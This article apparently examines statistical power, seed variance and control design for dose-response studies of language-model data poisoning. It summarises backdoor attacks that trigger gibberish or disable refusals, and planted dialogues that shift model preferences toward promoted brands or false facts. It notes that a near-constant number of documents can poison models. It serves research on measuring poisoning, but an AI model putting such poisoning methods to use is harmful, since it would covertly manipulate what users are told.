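# Training-seed variance and statistical power in dose–response studies of language model poisoning

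## What a dose–response study of poisoning measures

Data poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of a language model's training text to change how the finished model behaves. In a dose–response study of poisoning, researchers train several models on data that differ only in the amount of planted text, measure one behaviour in each finished model, and plot that behaviour against the amount. The method comes from pharmacology, where the dose is a quantity of a drug. Researchers hope to learn from the curve how much a given amount of planted text changes the behaviour, and the smallest amount that changes it at all.

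### Where the planted text enters

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant, for instance through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers. Post-training uses much less data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for the main pretraining stage of the open model Olmo 3 7B and 45 billion, less than 1% as many, for the post-training of the whole Olmo 3 family.

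Much of the research on poisoning concerns pretraining, because anyone can put text on the web and nobody can read trillions of tokens, whereas developers often check post-training data by hand. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted text only in the pretraining data, then post-trained their models on ordinary data, as a developer unaware of the poison would. An effect matters most to users if it survives post-training.

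### Backdoors and small preferences

Many poisoning experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger and to write normally otherwise. Zhang and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of attack. After post-training, their poisoned models still produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger and were indistinguishable from clean models on prompts without it. Some backdoors fail. A trigger meant to switch off a model's refusals had no measurable effect on safety after post-training. But when a backdoor works, the rate of the planted behaviour often jumps from near 0% to near 100%, which is large enough to detect with little or no statistical analysis.

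Untriggered poisoning affects every user, without a trigger phrase. Zhang and colleagues call their version belief manipulation. They chose 50 pairs of rival products and 50 pairs of facts to compare, such as the lengths of two rivers, and planted dialogues in which the assistant always sided with one member of each pair. To test a model, they compared the probability it gave to an answer favouring the promoted member with the probability it gave to one favouring the rival, using questions kept out of training.

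Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used the same kind of test on three pairs of rivals between which the model has to choose: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They measured a preference score, the percentage of comparisons in which the model favours the promoted member of the pair. Their clean models, trained without planted text, already scored near the middle of the scale, between 51.3% and 56.5%, depending on their size and whether they had gone through post-training.

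The effect on the score depends heavily on the stage of training at which it is measured. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), planted text amounting to 0.1% of the tokens raised the score from 52.5% to 71.5% before post-training. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the model scored 51.3% without planted text and 54.0% with it. At a tenth of the dose the fine-tuned model scored 54.6%, and at a hundredth 53.6%. A hundredfold increase in planted text therefore raised the fine-tuned score by only 0.4 percentage points, and the middle dose scored highest. The effect may level off at a very low dose, or the scores may differ by chance, and three scores alone are not enough to tell which.

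A dose–response study of poisoning measures the shift, which is the preference score of poisoned models minus that of clean controls. Researchers train the controls by the same recipe but without the planted text. A shift of two or three points in a score that starts near 50% is much harder to measure than a jump from 0% to 100%.

### Three units of dose

Researchers state the dose as a number of documents, a number of tokens, or a share of all training tokens. The choice of unit changes how large the same dose looks. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents that averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. They scaled the training data with the model, at about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 600 million parameters trained on about 12 billion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on about 260 billion. The table compares those two corpora with the pretraining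 data of Olmo 3 7B.

| Training data | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents of that length in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 5.93 trillion tokens | 0.000007% | about 3.5 million |

Anyone who compares models of different sizes therefore has to decide whether "the same dose" means the same share of the training data or the same number of poisoned documents, because the choice would change the dose–response curve even for identical models. Graf and colleagues held the share constant and trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so larger models saw more planted tokens. A share of 0.1% came to about 2.6 million planted tokens for the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, and about 52 million for the largest. Souly and colleagues held the number of documents constant and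 found that a near-constant number was enough to poison models of every size they tried.

A count of documents also doesn't show how long they are. Graf and colleagues simulated whether comments would survive web scraping, and those comments averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens. At that length, 250 comments would contain roughly a thirtieth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When a study reports the dose in all three units, readers don't have to estimate any of them.

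### What a seed fixes, and why one run is one draw

A run is one complete training of a model, from its initial weights to its final checkpoint, the saved copy that researchers then test. Each run involves at least two random choices, the initial weights and the order of the training documents. The computer generates these choices from a number called the training seed, so a new seed gives different initial weights and a different order of the same documents.

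The code determines what a seed controls, so "three seeds" can mean different things in different papers. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection of repeated pretraining runs, varied both the starting weights and the make-up of the batches, the groups of text that a model processes in one step. The software shuffled documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so different seeds changed the sequences themselves as well as their order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses one seed for the weights and another for the data order, so that its researchers could vary either alone. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, the seed set the weights but did not affect how the data was shuffled. All three runs in each group saw the data in the same order, so the paper treats the spread among them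 as a lower bound.

Data order is especially important in a poisoning study because it determines when the model trains on the planted text. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. If something similar holds for preferences, a run that trains on most of its planted documents early could end with a smaller shift than one that trains on them late, even at the same dose.

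In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to separate claims about an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from claims about the procedure that produced it. The procedure could have produced many other models, one for each seed, and a single run's score is one draw from the distribution of their scores. A claim about dose, such as "this much planted text moves preferences by three points", is about the procedure, so it describes the average over seeds.

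Researchers who compare one run with another tend to forget that the same recipe can score differently when only the seed changes. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe spending weeks interpreting differences between fine-tuning recipes, and building five more training corpora in response, on the assumption that the same recipe would return the same score if run twice. When they then retrained one recipe with only the seed changed, the score moved by 7.7 points.

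The computing power required explains much of the habit of training only one model per dose. One 1.3-billion-parameter run took Graf and colleagues roughly nine hours on four computing nodes with H100 chips, and a curve needs a run at every dose. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models to get three seeds for each of their 24 combinations of model, data and dose. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) cites limited computing power as the reason its main experiments use single runs.

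### A worked example: 52% against 55%

Suppose a team trains one model on clean data as a control and another on data with planted praise for brand A. The team gives both models the same 200 prompts, each asking them to choose between brand A and brand B. The clean model chooses A on 104 prompts (52%), and the poisoned model chooses it on 110 (55%). These numbers are invented, but they are close to what Graf and colleagues found in their largest model after fine-tuning.

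The planted text, the seed, or the choice of prompts may have caused the three-point gap. A second clean run with a different seed might have scored 55% without any planted text. The 200 questions are a small sample of what users might ask about the two brands, and another 200 might have shown no gap or a reversed one. Very likely all three factors contributed, but the team cannot determine from two runs how much each did.

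The prompts are the easiest part to deal with. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of questions. A score is then an estimate, and its standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the value that unlimited data would give. For a score near 50% on 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 points. For the difference between the two models, it is about 5 points if we treat each model as having answered a separate set of prompts, which is larger than the difference itself. Miller shows that this standard error usually falls when both models answer the same prompts and we compare them prompt by prompt.

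A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range extending about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Here it runs from roughly −7 to +13 points, so the data fit a sizeable shift towards brand A, no shift, or a shift the other way. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers calculated such intervals repeatedly in valid applications, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found that trained researchers get this wrong too.

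If the team uses 10,000 prompts and again gets 52% and 55%, the interval shrinks to about 1.6 to 4.4 points and no longer includes zero. The team can then be fairly confident that these two models differ. It still can't tell whether the planted text caused the difference, because the interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts.

The team has to train more models to learn how much the seed matters. Suppose five clean runs score 49%, 51%, 53%, 53% and 54%, each tested on enough prompts to make the error from prompts negligible. Their average is 52%, and their standard deviation, which describes how far single runs typically lie from the average, is 2 points. More runs would shrink the standard error of the average, which is 0.9 points here, but would only make the estimate of the standard deviation more precise. Habibzadeh (2025) observes in *On Using Standard Deviation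 or Standard Error of the Mean* that many authors print the standard error to make their data look less variable, so a reader of a dose–response curve should find out which of the two its error bars show.

A standard deviation of 2 points makes the original result weaker evidence that the planted text had an effect. If the scores of clean runs follow a bell curve with that spread, two clean runs will differ by 3 or more points about 29% of the time. A false positive occurs when a test finds a shift that the planted text didn't cause. Researchers usually set the false positive rate at 5%, but the actual rate matches only if all the test's assumptions are true, including any about seeds. A team that compared single runs on 10,000 prompts, and counted only the uncertainty from prompts, would declare a shift in more than 60% of comparisons between two clean models.

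The team can estimate a confidence interval for the planted text's effect by repeating runs at both doses. If five poisoned runs averaged 55% with the same spread as the five clean ones, the 95% confidence interval for the shift would be about 0.1 to 5.9 points, barely excluding zero.

Another team repeating the experiment might well miss the effect. Power is the probability that a study detects a shift of a stated size if that shift is real. With five runs on each side, a standard deviation of 2 points and a true shift of 3 points, power is about 55%. Nearly half of teams running this study would therefore report no significant shift, even though the planted text had an effect. Many researchers aim for 80% power. Greenland and colleagues calculate that even then, about a third of the time, only one of two studies of the same real effect will reach significance.

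## Choosing the outcome and the clean control

A team has to decide what to score and which models to compare before it can calculate statistical power, because these choices determine the size of the measured shift and the noise in it.

### The belief-manipulation experiment

The design comes from the belief-manipulation experiment of Zhang and colleagues. For each of their 100 pairs of products or facts, they had GPT-4o write 50 questions and two opposing answers to each. For example, one answer put Citroën ahead of Renault on roadside assistance, and the other was the same sentence with the names exchanged. They used 40 questions per pair in the planted dialogues and kept the other 10 for testing. They picked the promoted product at random, but for facts they always promoted the wrong answer.

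The planted dialogues made up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus. The researchers pretrained models of five sizes on it, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Poisoned models leaned consistently towards the promoted side on both products and facts. None of the shifts exceeded 25 percentage points, the upper limit of the chart that shows them.

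The paper announced the release of 105 checkpoints, covering 7 poisoning settings, 5 model sizes and 3 training stages. Since 7 × 5 × 3 = 105, none of the checkpoints can be from repeated seeds. The seven settings match the paper's four attacks at 0.1% plus three lower doses of the gibberish backdoor, the only attack for which the researchers ran a dose series. The experiment therefore provides only one dose for preferences, with one run per model size. Agreement between sizes is some evidence against chance, because if there were no real effect, five independent shifts would all favour the promoted side in only 1 in 32 experiments. But it doesn't show how much of any one shift is due to the seed.

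The number of settings also implies that all 100 pairs shared a run. If so, each pair received about 0.001% of the tokens. Graf and colleagues planted text about only one pair per run, so they could give that pair the full 0.1%. A study that promotes several pairs at once should therefore report the dose per pair as well as the total.

### Three scores for the same model

Zhang and colleagues' score is binary: a prompt is a win if the promoted answer is likelier than its mirror image, and a loss otherwise. A finer score uses the probabilities themselves. Adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to an answer's tokens gives the log-probability of the whole answer. *Layer of Truth* (2025), a study of poisoning during continued pretraining, measures belief as the difference between two answers' log-probabilities. For a promoted brand, this is:

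difference = log p(promoted answer | prompt) − log p(rival answer | prompt)

The binary score counts any positive difference as a win, so it records the sign of the difference but not its size. With natural logarithms, a difference of 1 means the promoted answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the rival.

The third option is to let the model write its answers, usually several per prompt, and count how often it picks the promoted brand.

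The table compares the three scores on invented data. The first three rows give the log-probability difference for each prompt. The last row assumes that the model always gives one of the two answers and samples them in proportion to their probabilities.

| | Clean | Low dose | Medium dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which brand is more reliable? | −2.0 | −0.8 | +1.2 | +3.2 |
| Which brand is cheaper to repair? | −1.5 | −0.3 | +1.7 | +3.7 |
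| Which brand is more comfortable? | +0.4 | +1.6 | +3.6 | +5.6 |
| **Prompts won** | 33% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| **Mean log-probability difference** | −1.0 | +0.2 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| **Expected share of sampled answers** | 30% | 52% | 86% | 98% |

The low dose more than triples the odds of the promoted answer on every prompt, but no difference changes sign, so the binary score stays at 33%. At the medium dose, the model prefers the promoted answer on all three prompts, and the score rises to 100%. The high dose strengthens the preference again, but the score can't rise any further. A plot of the binary score against dose would show no change, then a jump, then a plateau, even though the underlying preference rose at every step. With hundreds of prompts the curve would be smoother, because a few prompts would start with differences just below zero and flip at the low dose. It would still flatten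 as fewer prompts were left to flip.

Probability scores can also be less noisy, though published figures may overstate this. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights, then divided the mean score on each benchmark by the standard deviation across runs. On COPA, a test with two options per question, this ratio was 39 for accuracy and 662 for a probability score. But a model would get much of each mean score by guessing. Subtracting the chance level from the means lowers the ratios to about 14 and 46. On HellaSwag, which has four options, the same subtraction gives a higher ratio for accuracy (about 390) than for the probability score (about 230).

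*DataDecide* (2025), which used small models to predict which pretraining data would work best at larger scale, had similarly mixed results. Switching from accuracy to the probability of the correct answer raised the share of correct predictions on code tasks from a trivial level to 80%, but it didn't help on two mathematics benchmarks. A team can compare the two scores on its own task by dividing each score's shift in a pilot experiment by its standard deviation across clean runs.

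The main objection to log-probabilities is that they can change without changing any answer a user sees. Whether this objection holds depends partly on whether the developer has the chatbot sample its answers or always give the most likely one. In the low-dose column above, a chatbot that always gives its most likely answer would respond to all three prompts exactly as the clean model does, but one that samples would pick the promoted brand 52% of the time instead of 30%.

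The choice of outcome also depends on whether the model would ever write the sentences that researchers score. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) used both log-probabilities and sampled picks to measure how often models in three open series chose one brand over another. During DPO of OLMo 3 7B, the log-probability score rose from 37% to 51%, but the sampled picks rose only from 34% to 36%. In the other two series, the two measures stayed within a few points of each other. Scoring only the first token of the answer is riskier. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the option with the most likely first token differed from the option in the written answer 66% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 13% of the time for the 70-billion-parameter one, partly because the models refused to answer. Zhang and colleagues scored complete answers instead.

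When a study samples answers, the model may not choose at all. In Parikh's main test, 17% of replies contained no clear pick, and a more direct question got no brand in 58% of replies unless it also asked for a single name. Such replies can hide a preference. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, audited models for demographic bias and found that one commercial model declined to choose on 99.5% of ambiguous questions, although the probabilities it gave to the other options still favoured the stereotype. A team that samples answers has to decide beforehand whether to count a refusal as half a win, as a loss or not at all.

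The main outcome should depend on the claim being tested. Sampled answers suit a claim about what users will experience, and log-probabilities suit a search for the smallest trace of planted text. Recording all three scores takes little compute compared with training the models, but the team should choose the main score before seeing any results. Otherwise it can pick whichever score happens to show a shift, which raises the false positive rate.

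### Order, wording and held-out prompts

Many models favour an option because of its position in the question. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as which of two countries is larger, always in both orders. Early in the training of OLMo-2 32B, reversing the order changed the answer for 72.6% of pairs when the question was which of two people was born later. On the country question, the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 kept this bias throughout training, and both sizes are in the range that Zhang and colleagues poisoned.

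The standard remedy for position bias is to ask every question twice, once with the brands in each order. Mozo Quesada and colleagues summarise the two results with a mean and a gap. If a model picks the promoted brand with probability 0.9 when that brand comes first and 0.2 when it comes second, the mean is 0.55 and the gap is 0.7. The mean is the preference score, and it averages out the advantage of either position.

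With a binary score, averaging over both orders can hide the shift as well as the position effect. Suppose listing brand A first adds 2 to the log-probability difference, listing it second subtracts 2, and the model's preference for brand A is 0.4. The two orders give +2.4 and −1.6, which is one win and one loss. If planted text raises the preference to 1.4, they give +3.4 and −0.6, which is still one win and one loss. The binary score is 50% both times, but the mean log-probability difference rises from 0.4 to 1.4.

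Position often decides which text a model chooses. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 experiments in which models chose between two texts, and position alone settled between 8% and 84% of the choices, with a median of 40%. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) counts a pair as a tie when the model's choices in the two orders disagree, and notes that this pulls the scores of position-sensitive models towards 50% and widens their confidence intervals. Reporting the gap for every run helps because a change in position bias between clean and poisoned models would change how much of the shift the binary score can detect.

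The wording of a question also affects which brand a model gives. Parikh found that models asked to name a running shoe brand usually say Nike, but recommend Brooks when asked for advice. The most common brand changed in 26 of 42 product categories when the question moved from naming a brand to recommending and then picking one. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) reworded shopping questions without changing their meaning and measured the overlap between the recommended brands (the number in both sets divided by the number in either). The overlap averaged 0.288, 0.21 to 0.32 lower than when the same question was repeated.

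Those assistants searched for information before answering, so some of the instability may come from the search. When Parikh reworded the request for a recommendation, the most common brand across 14 models stayed the same in at least 34 of 39 categories. But individual models' answers can vary even when the most common brand does not change, and a poisoning study measures individual models. A team should therefore write several paraphrases of each question and use the same set for every run. Any wording that favours one brand will then also favour it in the clean models.

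Test prompts also must not appear in the planted text. A model that saw a question and its answer hundreds of times in training might repeat the answer without having any general preference for the brand. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by holding out ten questions per pair, but GPT-4o wrote these alongside the 40 training questions, so they are probably similar in style. A stricter test would add other kinds of prompts, such as a user describing their needs and asking which car to buy.

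### Why 50% is not the neutral point

A model with no planted text rarely scores exactly 50%, even when every question appears in both orders. Graf and colleagues' clean models all scored above it. One reason is that models pick up preferences from ordinary text. Chan and colleagues found that models early in training tend to choose whichever name has appeared more often in the training data, and their corpus mentioned China 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million times. In factual pairs, the promoted answer is wrong, so a clean model that has learned the right one will score below 50%. Names also differ in their number of tokens, which affects the log-probability of an answer. A clean control has the same tendencies, so subtracting its score removes them from the shift, at least on average.

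The control has to match the poisoned run in everything except the planted text. Chan and colleagues' main experiment, though not about poisoning, is a good example. They trained small models on data containing 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% synthetic comparisons and filled the rest of a fixed token budget with ordinary text, so the models at 0% trained for as long as the others. They also ran three seeds at every dose, including 0%.

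The clean control also needs the same post-training as the poisoned model. In Parikh's three series of open models, DPO moved the choice between two brands by 11 to 24 points, even though the preference data barely mentioned brands. A team that compared a poisoned chatbot with a clean model that had not been post-trained could mistake a change of that size for the effect of the planted text.

Studies that fine-tune an existing model can also compare the trained model with the original, as *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) does. This comparison controls for the model's earlier preferences but not for the effect of the same amount of training on ordinary text. Pretraining studies can't use it, because a model with random initial weights has no preferences worth measuring.

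Planted text also mentions the brands, and the mentions alone might change the score. Zhang and colleagues' dialogues named both rivals, which kept the number of mentions roughly equal, but text that praises one brand without naming its competitor adds mentions of only that brand. To separate the effect of praise from the effect of mentions, a team could train an additional control on the same amount of neutral text about the promoted brand.

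### The spread of clean runs

Several clean runs, each with a different seed, show the null distribution, which is the spread of scores to expect when the planted text has no effect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use reruns with only the seed changed as their control condition and describe the spread as "the distribution of results produced by doing nothing at all".

Take the five clean runs from the worked example, with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 2 points. If clean scores follow a bell curve, 95% of further clean runs should fall within a range of

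52 ± 2.78 × 2 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 52 ± 6.1.

The 2.78 is larger than the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and the 1/5 allows for the error in their average. A single poisoned run at 55% is well inside this range. With the same standard deviation, the margin would be 9.9 points for three clean runs and 4.7 for ten. With two clean runs, it would be 31 points, which makes the comparison almost useless.

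A simpler check, which doesn't assume a bell curve, is whether a poisoned run scores higher than every clean run. If the planted text does nothing, a poisoned run has a one in six chance of scoring higher than all five clean ones. The team would need 19 clean runs to bring that chance down to one in 20.

Each clean run should be trained separately, from initial weights to the end of post-training. Fine-tuning one pretrained model five times would show only the variation from fine-tuning. Comparing every dose with the same clean run carries that run's error into every point on the curve.

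Zhang and colleagues' checkpoints could supply a rough null distribution for their own experiment. By the count above, six of the seven settings contain no planted comparisons, only backdoors that need a trigger, so the six models at each size could serve as near-clean controls for the preference test. If they all started from the same initial weights, though, their spread would be too small.

### Control entity pairs

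A second kind of control scores the poisoned models on entity pairs that the planted text never mentions, such as two coffee brands in a study that promotes a car. If those scores shift too, the models have changed more broadly. Training can have such side effects. Parikh found that as OLMo 3 7B went from base model to DPO, its probability of choosing pesto when asked for a sauce rose from 5% to 67%, while its probability of choosing ketchup fell from 72% to 6%.

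Suppose the promoted pair rises by 4 points between clean and poisoned runs, and the control pairs rise by an average of 1.5. Subtracting one from the other leaves 2.5 points that are specific to the promoted pair. The subtraction also removes any seed noise that moves all pairs together, but it adds the noise of the control pairs. If every pair varies equally between runs, and ρ is the correlation between any two pairs' scores across runs, then using k control pairs multiplies the variance of the shift by

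(1 − ρ)(1 + 1/k).

Subtracting the control pairs raises the variance by 60% with one pair and a correlation of 0.2, but lowers it by 44% with nine pairs and a correlation of 0.5. The team can estimate the correlation from its clean runs and decide whether to subtract the control pairs or report them alongside the main result.

If each run plants text about only one pair, it can serve as a control for the pairs promoted in the other runs, so the controls require no extra training. The pairs should come from unrelated industries. Praise for Boeing, for example, might also change how a model compares two airlines, and subtracting that change would make the effect of the planted text look smaller than it is.

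## How much language models differ between training seeds

Before training its first model, a team has to guess the between-run standard deviation, which is the spread of true scores among runs that differ only in training seed. It can base the guess on published results from several groups that each trained one language model many times. None of these groups planted any text, so their models are large sets of clean controls. But their figures don't carry over directly, because the groups tested knowledge, grammar, stereotypes and safety rather than brand preferences.

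### Average scores

Sellam and colleagues' 25 copies of BERT are all the same size, and BERT fills in missing words instead of writing text. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models, which are closer in size to a chatbot. These models differed only in their initial weights, and the table gives the spread of their scores after 210 billion tokens of training.

| Test | Questions | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | The same, in questions |
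|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.04 | 2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.75 | 3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.87 | 10 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 76.9% | 0.39 | 7 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a description) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.12 | 12 |
| MMLU (exam questions), answer letters | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.49 | 69 |
| MMLU, written answers | 14,042 | 37.5% | 0.12 | 17 |

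COPA has 100 questions, so two changed answers move the score by 2 points. HellaSwag is a hundred times longer, and twelve changed answers move its score by 0.12 points. Much of the spread between seeds on short tests therefore comes from having few questions. For the same reason, scores on a preference test with 200 prompts will vary more than scores on one with 10,000.

MMLU appears twice because the researchers scored the same questions in two ways. When the models had to pick the letter of an answer, they scored barely above chance, with a standard deviation of 0.49 points. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the written answers, the models scored higher and the standard deviation fell to 0.12 points. A clean model choosing between two brands may be closer to the letter-picking case, because there is no correct answer for all the runs to learn.

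*DataDecide* covers more training configurations with fewer seeds for each: 25 corpora and 14 model sizes, with three seeds per combination. At 1 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 points for some corpora on most tasks. That figure probably overstates the typical spread, because three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. Even if every corpus had the same true standard deviation, the largest of 25 such estimates would typically be almost twice the true value.

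DataDecide planned to train all three seeds to the end only at 1 billion parameters. At the 13 smaller sizes, it stopped the second and third seeds at 25% of the compute of a full 1-billion-parameter run, but small models finish their planned training long before that. A full 1-billion-parameter run used about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, so the limit was about 1.75 × 10²⁰. The model card *DataDecide c4 4M* lists a model with 530 million parameters and 53 billion training tokens. Under the common estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, training that model took 1.69 × 10²⁰ operations, just under the limit. By this estimate, the limit cut short only the next size up, which DataDecide labels 750M.

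Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) report in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that some of their smaller runs continued past their planned end. One 150-million-parameter run reached 351,260 steps instead of the planned 38,157. They therefore compared seeds at a step that every run of the same size had reached, which was 37,500 for the 150-million-parameter models and 45,000 for the 300-million-parameter models. The runs may still not be fully comparable, because a run with a longer schedule may have had a different learning rate at that step.

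### Individual answers

Two runs can have the same average score and still answer many questions differently. van der Wal and colleagues assembled ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. At each size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent across seeds, with two exceptions at the largest size. The researchers then compared each run's answers with those of the run with seed 0, using Cohen's kappa:

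κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means two models always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance. At the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. If two models choose among four options and pick each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

Agreement between the runs, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 of 143,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The models had learned very little at the peak, and the researchers suspect that the runs agreed because they had all begun with the same wrong default answers.

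Average scores can be stable despite this because the disagreements mostly cancel out. Suppose two clean runs each favour brand A on about half of 200 prompts, and their kappa is 0.5. With two options, chance agreement is 50%, so the runs disagree on a quarter of the prompts, or 50. If each disagreement is equally likely to raise either run's score, the scores will typically differ by √50, or about 7 prompts, which is 3.5 percentage points. With 10,000 prompts, the runs would disagree on 2,500, but their scores would typically differ by only 50 prompts, or 0.5 points.

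This cancellation is weaker in a preference test, where all the prompts concern the same two brands. HellaSwag's questions describe thousands of unrelated situations, so a run that misses one isn't especially likely to miss the next. But a run that happens to associate Citroën with reliability may favour it on most preference prompts, and adding more prompts about Citroën and Renault won't average that away. Benchmark figures therefore probably understate the between-run standard deviation of a preference score.

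In the PolyPythias runs, seeds that did well on one task tended to do well on others. For each model size, the researchers rescaled the final accuracy on four tasks to have a variance of 1 across seeds, then averaged the four. The variance of that average would be 0.25 if the tasks varied independently and 1 if they were perfectly correlated. It was between 0.58 and 0.84 at the four smaller sizes, which implies an average correlation between tasks of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. Preferences about unrelated brands are probably less correlated, which would make subtracting control entity pairs less useful.

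van der Wal and colleagues show the spread of their scores in charts of medians and interquartile ranges and don't list standard deviations. But they have released the checkpoints, so anyone can test all 50 final models on a new set of prompts and calculate the standard deviation directly.

### Runs that go wrong

The two exceptions were the 410-million-parameter runs with seeds 3 and 4. Their accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for that size, and they were the only runs whose training loss, the model's error in predicting the next token, spiked. Only two of the 50 runs failed, but both were among the ten at the largest size, so three runs picked at random from those ten would have a 53% chance of including at least one failure.

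A single run like this can dominate a small study. An odd score from a poisoned run may look like an effect of the planted text, while one from a clean control widens the null distribution and can hide a real shift. Loss curves show such failures without the preference score, so a team can write a rule for excluding runs before it sees the results. A loss spike is a different problem from a planted preference that takes hold in only some healthy runs.

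Stopping bad runs early would save little compute. Weight statistics predicted which 410-million-parameter runs would end up with low accuracy, but they were reliable only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

### Gender bias

The closest thing to a preference score in this collection comes from tests of gender bias. One test measures the share of sentence pairs in which the model gives a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to a similar one without the stereotype. Another measures how often the model prefers a male word to a female one. These scores varied widely between seeds. van der Wal and colleagues suggest that this is because the tests are weak, with too few or badly written items, and not because the models really differ in bias.

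Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. Every run was scored on the same items, and comparing probabilities involves no random sampling, so the runs really did differ on those items. It is unknown whether they would differ in the same way on other items about gender, but a longer test could settle this. As the number of items grows, the spread should shrink if the runs differ only in their responses to particular sentences, but much of it should remain if some runs are more biased than others.

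The same question arises for brands, where it matters more. Researchers who blame the prompts for the spread among a poisoning study's clean runs may wrongly expect more prompts to remove real differences between runs.

### Initial weights and data order

*Pre-training under infinite compute* shows how much the initial weights and the data order each contribute to variation between runs, because it used a separate seed for each. The researchers trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens, with five runs in each of three conditions, and measured the loss on held-out text.

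| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

If the two sources acted independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) would add. Varying both would then give a standard deviation of √(0.0076² + 0.0072²), or about 0.0105, well above the measured 0.0082.

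One explanation is that the sum counts part of the variance twice. The variance in final loss may come partly from the initial weights (W), partly from the data order (D) and partly from the particular combination of the two (C). Varying only the weights produces W + C, because each new set of weights also makes a new combination with the fixed order. Similarly, varying only the order produces D + C. Varying both produces W + D + C, so the sum of the first two includes C twice. Solving the three equations attributes about 23% of the variance to the weights, 14% to the order and 63% to the combination.

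This makes sense because training is unstable. A small early change of any kind alters every later update, so the run ends somewhere else. The researchers likewise explain their result by saying that a little instability is enough to produce most of the variance in the final loss. With only five runs per condition, though, the percentages are very rough. A 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation from five runs extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so these results alone can't rule out that the two sources simply add up.

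Chang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that tiny changes are enough to make training runs diverge. They started three 1-billion-parameter runs with the same seed, code and settings. Graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding makes the sums differ slightly. The runs' weights differed by a few parts per million after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. The researchers also repeated an earlier run twice in full, with the same seed. The distance between each repeat's final weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the final weights of two runs with different seeds.

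Varying only the initial weights or only the data order produced around 90% of the full standard deviation in loss, so a team that can vary only one would miss little of the variation in loss. Madaan and colleagues varied only the initial weights, so their figures may be only slightly too low. But loss is an average over millions of tokens of ordinary text, while a planted preference depends on a small number of documents. Data order could therefore matter more for a preference score, because it determines when the model sees those documents. Van der Wal and colleagues released six extra runs at 160 million parameters, three varying only the data order and three only the initial weights. The training data for these runs contains no planted text, but a team could use them to compare how much each source changes preferences in unpoisoned models.

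### Rare words and rarely mentioned brands

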